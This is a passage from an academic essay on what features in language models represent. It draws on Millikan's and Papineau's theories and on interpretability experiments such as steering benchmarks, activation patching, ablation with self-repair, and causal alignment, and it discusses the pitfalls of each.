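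Millikan argues that some simple representations describe and direct at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks, and the call means both that there is food there and that they should come and eat. The call leads directly to action, so the chicks needn't form a belief about food and combine it with a desire to eat. Millikan considers the call more basic than a description joined to an instruction, because a purely descriptive state is useless to an animal that can't combine it with a goal.

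Millikan concludes from the call that one representation can have two different contents, each relative to a different role. The review classifier's unit fits this pattern fairly well. Its firing describes the review as a complaint and directs the later layers to raise the complaint score.

For the hair feature, the answer may depend on whether the model is in pre-training or generating text. In pre-training, the next word already exists, and the model only assigns probabilities to the possible words. If the feature raises the probability of "hair" and the next word is "hand", the feature was misleading, as a wrong inventory would be. When the model generates text, there is no existing word to match. A program chooses the next word using the model's probabilities, so by raising the probability of "hair", the feature helps make its own prediction come true.

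Since Millikan bases function on history, a model that has only had pre-training would have descriptive features. Later training that rewards the model for what it writes could give some of them a directive function too.

However, a state can cause behaviour without being an instruction. Ward (2026) argues that directive representations explain how a system reaches an outcome under varying conditions, so a directive state must contribute to that outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. A feature that always raises the scores of the same few words doesn't seem to meet this requirement.

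A sadness feature in Llama 3.1 comes closer to being evidence for an instruction. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) amplified it and gave the model cheerful openings about summer and about the best thing that ever happened to someone. The model turned both into unhappy stories, which needed quite different words. This is still not strong evidence, since the researchers set the feature to an unusually high strength. We would also want to know whether the feature has a similar role when the model writes a sad story without amplification.

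### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to how often a feature's causes and effects suggest different labels. It compares methods of finding directions by scoring detection and steering separately. The tests covered two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from existing labels of autoencoder features.

To test detection, a language model wrote passages that did or didn't express each concept. Some of the passages without the concept were deliberately difficult, such as ones that used a related word in another sense. The score is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

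To test steering, the researchers added the direction to the model's activations while it responded to ten instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to score steering at that strength.

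| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept in examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
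| Asking the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe and the difference in averages detect concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score is less than half as high. The autoencoder results are more relevant to labelling. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detects a concept raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but makes steering slightly worse.

This could happen, for example, if one unit's activation is the concept's strength plus some noise, and a second unit contains only the same noise. A probe could then recover the concept perfectly by subtracting the second unit from the first. But steering along the probe's direction would also change the second unit, which the concept never affects. The difference in averages is a noisier detector, but steering along it changes only the first unit, as the concept itself would.

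The low steering scores show that success at detection is poor evidence of success at steering. But detecting and producing a concept don't always require separate directions, since ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can do reasonably well at both if researchers train it to.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores for autoencoders are also partly due to the labels, which an automatic pipeline wrote from activating text. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

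### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues addressed the same problem by giving each autoencoder feature one score for its causes and another for its effects. They began with the *logit lens*, which multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature would most directly promote.

The *input score* is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, the researchers amplified the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p* and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, they calculated

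(1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

and subtracted the same quantity without the amplification.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Features in the layers between scored low on both. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the hair feature scored 0 and 0.81.

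A feature with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. Amplifying the "primary" feature changed the model's writing drastically, but towards "school", which isn't among the feature's top tokens. A few features scored high on both measures and still had surprising effects. One whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one whose top token was "entered" made it write "into". In these cases, the model seems to be continuing from the word rather than repeating it.

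Selecting features by their output scores helps with steering. Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Their paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but it compares the filtered features with AxBench's original scores, which were lower than the scores in their own unfiltered run. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features fell below the threshold, so the method helps identify features that steer well but doesn't provide a way to steer towards every concept on the list.

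Later work supports the general point but makes the role of depth less clear. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features whose activity correlates most with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering towards it.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected features that were more active on a task's prompts than on neutral ones, and discarded those that hardly affected the output. Some of the remaining features still could not steer the model at any tested strength. In a model with 9 billion parameters, the share of such features was 2.7% at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36. Late features may promote recognisable words, as Arad and colleagues found, and still be a weak way to change what the model does.

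### Labels written from effects

If labels based on activating text don't predict effects, researchers can write labels from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for a label:

- text that activates the feature most strongly
- the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's logit-lens list
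- the tokens whose scores change most when researchers amplify the feature in 32 random passages.

In each case, a language model turned the evidence into a description. The study covered autoencoder features and single neurons from four language models, with at least 2,500 features from each.

The researchers tested every description against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group produced higher activation on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature and two random features, one at a time, while the model being studied continued open-ended prompts. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

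Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test and generally worse on the output test, often by a wide margin. Descriptions that combined evidence from inputs and outputs usually did best on both tests. On Gemma 2, they beat the best single-source descriptions by 6% to 10%.

One feature shows why it helps to combine evidence about inputs and outputs. It is active mainly on text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. "Business" and "war" are each poor labels alone, but together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

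Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input-based and logit-lens descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so mismatches could be more common among features in general.

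Evidence about a feature's effects can help researchers find what activates it. Some autoencoder features are "dead", meaning they were never active in the large sample of text used to label them. The researchers wrote prompts using such features' output descriptions and the tokens the features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features they tried from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from another part of the layers. Most successful prompts were a start-of-text marker and one of the listed tokens. For these features at least, the words that activate a feature are closely related to the words it promotes or suppresses.

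### Coffee and coffins

A wrong label can make a feature's causes and effects seem to disagree when they don't. Ronge and colleagues examined a feature labeled "references to coffee" near the end of Llama 3.1. It was active on both "coffee" and "coffin" because it responded to the token "coff". They suppressed the feature and had the model complete a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The original model wrote about a coffin, and the altered one used words like "casket".

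The feature's causes and effects agree closely, but the label is wrong about both. A feature labelled "Morocco" turned out to concern the letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". Testing effects exposed these errors, but a wider sample of activating text would have exposed them too.

Other cases look more like real disagreements. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" was active on "Racing Pigeon". When the researchers amplified it and asked for an example of a bird, the model's answer changed from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths. Amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at low strength, and to tennis only at twice that strength. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee" but had different effects.

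Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so we can't infer from them how common such cases are. They conclude that researchers concerned with safety should worry less about what a feature represents and more about which effects it reliably produces. That is sensible advice for controlling a model, but as a view about meaning it would have the same problem as labelling the "primary" feature "school".

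### One content or several?

A consumer-side theorist could accept that a feature has several contents and attach each to a particular consumer. Suppose, as before, that the review classifier has a second output for enthusiasm. The exclamation-mark unit would then mean "complaint" for the verdict and "enthusiastic customer" for the enthusiasm output. These meanings don't contradict each other, just as a red flag can mean different things on a beach and at a racetrack.

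This approach also lets researchers state errors clearly. If none of the complaints came from enthusiastic customers, the unit was right 160 times out of 200 for the first output and 40 times out of 200 for the second. The approach works well when a network has a few known consumers. With 448 attention heads, a full list of contents would be too long to use, and if a head responds differently in different contexts, even the full list might not be enough. A researcher could include only the consumers that matter for the behaviour being studied, but would first have to find them.

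The opposite approach is to look for a single content that all the consumers share, as Papineau does for kimu whose red-detecting state has several uses. This worked well for "primary", since every use of that feature seems to depend on the same fact about the text. It also works for the coffin feature, which concerns the token "coff" however the model uses it.

It works less well for the review classifier. No review in the example is both a complaint and enthusiastic, so no condition makes both outputs succeed. "Strong feeling" covers all 200 reviews, but only because it amounts to "complaint or enthusiasm". This is the disjunction problem again, now caused by the consumers. Adding consumers could broaden the shared content until the unit could hardly ever be wrong.

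A third option is to give each feature one label for what activates it and another for what it causes, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results are a good practical argument for doing so. It may seem to follow from Millikan's claim that one state can have two contents, but her contents are different from these labels. If a shiny bead made the hen call, the call would still mean that there was food, because coming to it helps chicks only when there is food. What sets off a state, what it causes and when its effect is a success are separate facts:

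| State | What sets it off | What it causes | When this succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The frog's visual state | A small, dark, moving thing | The tongue flicks out | The thing is food |
| The exclamation-mark unit | Repeated exclamation marks | The complaint score rises | The review is a complaint |
| The business feature | Text about business or competition | Words about war become more likely | The text is about to mention a trade war, bidding war or the like |

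Two labels, one for what activates a unit and one for its effect, cover the middle two columns. For the review classifier, "active on repeated exclamation marks, raises the complaint score" lets an engineer predict when the unit will fire and what it will do. To report an error rate, the engineer also has to name an output and a standard of success, as in "wrong on 40 of 200 reviews when the task is to find complaints".

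## Can experiments show what a model uses?

An engineer who says that the review classifier's unit "raises the complaint score" needs an experiment to back this up. On a consumer-side definition, we find out what a feature means through experiments of the same kind, so the definition is only as easy to apply as the experiments are to trust. When researchers say that a model uses a state, they may be making any of three claims:

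- The state matters, because changing it changes the output.
- It matters because of a particular piece of information, such as whether the review has repeated exclamation marks.
- It plays a particular role, such as adding a fixed amount to the complaint score.

### Ablation, patching and alignment

Ablation tests whether a state matters. Researchers can remove a single direction from the state, or replace the whole state with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. The choice of replacement can affect the result.

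In *activation patching*, the replacement comes from an input that researchers choose for the information it contains. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, explain it with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but swap in the stored activation.
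3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

The more alike the two inputs are, the more we learn about which information matters. In the review classifier, we could take the unit's state from "Broken again!!!" and patch it into "Broken again." If the complaint score rises to match, the unit matters because of the punctuation or something that comes with it, such as the review's length. Harding's interventions test the same claim by removing one piece of information and leaving the rest alone.

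Researchers can also patch a single direction. If *v* has length 1, and *a*_A and *a*_B are the activations for the donor input and the recipient input, the patched activation is

*a*_B + (*v*·*a*_A − *v*·*a*_B) *v*.

To find out what role a state plays, we need to test rival accounts where they predict different results. Suppose we silence the exclamation-mark unit on an angry review and the complaint score falls from 6 to 3. The unit might add 3 to the score, or it might double the score from the words. On a happy review whose words alone score −3, silencing the unit would lower the score from 0 to −3 if the unit adds 3, but raise it from −6 to −3 if the unit doubles. Hu and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind because several accounts of what a component does often fit the same effect on the output.

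*Alignment with a causal model* tests a role more systematically. Researchers write an algorithm with named intermediate variables, match each variable to part of the network, and check whether swapping a variable's value in the algorithm has the same result as swapping the matching part of the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding two-digit numbers. If the algorithm computes 27 + 64 but takes its carry from 18 + 11, which has no 1 to carry, it gets 81 instead of 91. The network should also answer 81 after the corresponding swap. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

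A variable may correspond to a direction rather than to particular units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which learns a rotation of the activations under which the swaps most often produce the output that the algorithm predicts.

| Experiment | What a positive result lets us say | What it leaves open |
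| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | The state matters on these inputs, compared with this replacement | Which of the things it carries is responsible |
| Patching | Transferring the state is enough to move the output towards the donor's | Whether the model normally depends on it, and whether other states would do as well |
| Alignment | The network behaves like this algorithm under the swaps we tried | Whether a different algorithm would match equally well |

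### Later components can hide a loss

Ablating a component can have little effect even when the model uses it, because later components sometimes compensate for what was removed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this for single attention heads. A head's *direct effect* is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have compensated for about 0.3.

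Earlier studies found such compensation on narrow tasks or after removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads while several models processed ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. The models partly compensated for many heads in later layers. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes replacing a head's output raised the correct token's score.

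Some of this compensation occurs without any later component responding. Before a language model computes its token scores, it divides the final activation by a number proportional to the activation's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the activation, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose they grow by 2%, the correct token's score was 15, and the ablated head had contributed 0.5. The new score is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

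Compensation can also occur because a later component normally counteracts an earlier one. If an early component adds *x* to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports an example from GPT-2, in a task where the model must name the person who receives something. After researchers ablated three heads that supply the name, two heads that normally suppress it accounted for 39% of the compensation.

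These results count against defining "used" to mean that the output would have been different without the state. By that definition, a head is never used if later heads fully compensate for its removal, which seems wrong. A fridge running on mains power uses the mains even if a backup generator would have started the moment the power failed. Similarly, a head can contribute to an answer that would have been the same without it. It's better to ask whether *later computation* would have been different. When later heads compensate, they do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, and researchers can detect that by looking inside the model.

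Ablation can also exaggerate a component's role. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped a bird from singing properly. Birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden change had disrupted other circuits that depended on the region's activity.

### A patch can wake a dormant pathway

Positive results can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A small network based on their example shows how. It turns an input *x* into three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

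0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3) = *x*.

Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 would have an effect but is always zero. Only unit 3 passes the input on. Suppose the recipient input is 1 and the donor input is 5.

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
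| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two activations differ by 4/√2 along the direction, so the patch adds (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). Unit 1 differs between the two inputs, and because the direction also includes unit 2, the patch switches unit 2 on. The output is exactly what a successful patch should give, although neither unit contributes to the output in a normal run.

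Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2, using sentences that mention two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something. If Mary and John go shopping and John gives away some milk, the next word should be "Mary". They searched for a direction that carries the order of the names, first among the hidden units of a layer 8 block that processes each token separately. Patching along the direction they found there reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they dropped the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction was 13.5%, and patching the block's whole activation slightly increased the preference. They also searched the residual stream after the same layer, and the direction they found there passed these checks. Patching along it reversed the preference, and dropping the part that the relevant later attention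 heads can't read made little difference.

They also ran the search on a version of the block with random weights and found a direction with an even larger effect than the original direction, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block learned.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that dropping the ineffective part of a direction also makes a good direction look bad. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) In the small network, the obvious direction to patch is unit 3, or (0, 0, 1). Only changes along (0, 2, 1) affect the output, and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

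The same calculation for the suspicious direction gives 2.6, so the test makes the good direction look worse than the bad one. If we rescale what is left of each direction to length 1 before patching, both give 5, so the test flags neither direction and can't distinguish them in this network.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the suspicious direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. A large relative drop in preference can also come from a tiny change in probability. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference roughly halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads usually contribute to this kind of task, so patching one component may not be enough to change the answer.

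In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed which facts a larger GPT-2 model recalled, fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction fitted to one pair tests only the algorithm "return the donor's answer", which there is little reason to test.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about the geometry of the model's activations. Their reply shows that we need a better test for dormant pathways, but unit 2 in the small network is still zero for every input. It would be wrong to conclude from the last row of the table that the network normally gets its answer from units 1 and 2.

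### Joining two unrelated directions

An alignment can mislead even without a dormant unit. *Parasite Features* tested a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). With an alignment trained on Pythia-1B, the donor subject's gender strongly influenced whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb after a swap. The alignment had joined a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. This required only a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates.

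That rule is implausible, but the same method also found a plausible feature in Llama-3.1-8B, the carry in two-digit addition. The carry had already been proposed in a benchmark for interpretability methods as a variable that models might use. When Sutter and colleagues removed the feature's two dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently wasn't relying on the supposed carry feature, although Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that later components might have compensated for the removal.

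A better check is to see where ordinary inputs lie. Sutter and colleagues also trained an alignment for real subject-verb agreement. Without intervention, prompts with plural subjects lay in the region where the model produces plural verbs, and prompts with singular subjects lay in the singular region. Under the invented rule, prompts about men and prompts about women formed separate groups, but neither group lay where the model would produce a plural verb, and only an intervention could move a prompt there. Sutter and colleagues therefore define a feature by two components, one that determines its value from the input and one that determines its effect on the output.

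### Matching almost any algorithm

An alignment doesn't have to be linear, and more flexible alignments make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, given these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
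- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network's units can be divided into groups that follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network already solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps between states that actual inputs can produce, and it allows any one-to-one map between activations and the variables to be aligned. Roughly, the match is possible because each activation identifies the input that produced it. An arbitrarily complex map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do and select an activation that leads to the same answer, in which case the map performs the computation we wanted to attribute to the network.

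To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, the researchers trained small networks to judge whether the vectors in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, two of the algorithms they tried matched the network much less well at the third layer than at earlier layers. With flexible non-linear maps, both algorithms matched it almost perfectly at every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the match was over 80% accurate.

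A further experiment tested the Pythia language models on the naming task studied in GPT-2. Non-linear maps reached 100% agreement under intervention on untrained models of every size, including sizes that don't learn the task even with training. Perfect agreement is therefore not enough to show that a network implements an algorithm, since these untrained networks couldn't do the task.

The maps worked on new sentences, but not when those sentences used names absent from training. Testing on new names is a useful check, because a researcher who has found a real variable should be able to swap its value even when the map hasn't seen the names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that generalises, so it doesn't show that every successful alignment is worthless.

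Another remedy is to allow only linear maps, whose accuracy followed the 410-million-parameter model's own progress on the task more closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* noted in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though some had been found in small recurrent networks. This gives linear maps some support, but researchers who mainly use them are unlikely to find exceptions. The gender rule also shows that linear maps can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use.

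### Activations the model never produces

Many misleading interventions put the model into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods do this. The change is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it can also trigger computation the model never performs on real inputs while still producing the expected answer.

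To find out how often interventions succeed for the wrong reason, we would have to know the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, arranged this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, each added unit outputs

max(0, *u*·*x* − *b*),

where *x* is the input to a later layer, *u* is a fixed direction and *b* is slightly above the largest value of *u*·*x* on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every prompt until an intervention pushes the activation further. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could see which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them.

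Distributed alignment search often found the hidden pathways added to the models. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", an added pathway produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the search's successes, at least for the three kinds of pathway that push individual units outside their normal range. The proportions were lower for subject-verb agreement, from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the kind of pathway.

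In the "he" or "she" task, two common measures of how far a patched activation is from normal ones did worse than guessing at catching these cases, because successes that used a hidden pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than real successes did. Liu and Chen used a better test. They forced each unit in later layers back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well except when the pathway kept every unit within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual, where no version of the test was reliable.

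In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions seemed to depend on units outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when the search had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real information. In that case, 49 of its 154 successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious. The test detects most pathways that push units out of range, but it caught at most 2.6% of subtler pathways, so we still know very little about how common the subtler ones are.

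Researchers can also change the search itself. Liu and Chen did this in GPT-2 by adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. In the "he" or "she" task, the share of successes that came mostly from a visible hidden pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%, and the search still succeeded on 87% to 89% of examples.

### Causal standards for interpretability

Two papers from 2026 propose general standards for moving from experiments to claims about mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues use a ladder from the theory of causation, with rungs for what goes together, what happens when we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they want to know, which interventions they will use, and which explanations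 would still fit the results.

The exclamation-mark unit shows why the last requirement matters. If it is tested only on angry reviews, "adds 3" and "doubles the score" both fit the results, so a careful researcher would report only what the two descriptions have in common. Testing it on happy reviews would distinguish them.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, often because of words like "encodes" or "the circuit". That figure depends partly on how strongly the researchers interpreted each word. They attribute the problem to unsettled terminology rather than bad experiments.

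On Pearl's ladder of causation, the claim that a component was necessary for a particular output belongs on the highest rung, where evidence is hardest to get. The obstacle in medicine is that nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but we can run a neural network on the same prompt with and without a component. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed, such as whether to let later attention heads compensate, and to know which concept the change corresponds to.

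Hu and colleagues draw their principles from the history of neuroscience. Besides separating relevance from role, they recommend treating the choice of units, directions or circuits as a hypothesis to test, working out how components depend on one another, and checking which parts of an explanation still hold when conditions change. They describe an experiment on mice in which activity in both halves of the brain predicts an upcoming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due, suggesting that each half could restore the other.

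Researchers could use the same approach to learn from compensation in language models, rather than treating it only as a source of error. They could ablate a head and its suspected substitute separately and then together to find out how the two depend on each other.

### Bad tests or a bad definition?

Most of these failures are problems with the tests rather than the definition. When Liu and Chen say that an intervention succeeded for the wrong reason, they mean that it worked through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This assumes that there is a fact about what the model does use, and a test that gets this fact wrong gives no reason to doubt the definition.

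The failures rule out the crude definition that a state means whatever we can make the model do by changing it. Under that definition, the direction through units 1 and 2 of the small network would carry the input just as well as unit 3 does. Papineau and Millikan avoid this result because a pathway that was inactive throughout training can't explain any past success. A consumer-side theorist who cares only about present use needs to add that the use must occur on ordinary inputs.

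A harder problem is that more than one algorithm may match a network. Wu and colleagues note that a network can compute *x* as *x* − *x* + *x*, so several accounts of how it copies its input may be equally accurate. If two algorithms match a network under every legitimate intervention, no further experiment of this kind can distinguish them. We can still report what the algorithms have in common. In the case of modular addition, the rival explanations shared an account of what the layer as a whole supplies.

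To choose between causal stories, we often also need evidence about the producer. Suppose a second network has the same output weights as the small network, but its hidden units are (*x*, *x*/2, 0). Both networks return *x* for every input, but unit 3 produces the whole output in the original network, while unit 2 does in the new one (2 × *x*/2 = *x*). The computation downstream of the hidden units is identical, so we can find out which unit each network uses only by looking at how the inputs affect the units. A consumer-side theorist can accept this without conceding that what makes a unit active determines what it means.

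Alignment experiments go further because they include a producer-side condition in the test. Suppose we compare two algorithms for the review classifier. One raises the complaint score when the donor review has repeated exclamation marks, and the other raises it when the donor review is a complaint. We then patch the exclamation-mark unit using donors chosen at random from the 1,000 reviews. The first algorithm always predicts the network's response. The second fails for the 40 reviews from delighted customers and the 140 complaints that don't activate the unit, so its accuracy is 82%.

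The experiment therefore favours "exclamation marks", even though it measures effects on the output. This is because it counts every disagreement between the unit and the label as a failure of the label. A consumer-side theorist would say that the 40 delighted customers are the unit's mistakes, and that a test can't show what the unit means if it never counts a disagreement as the unit's mistake.
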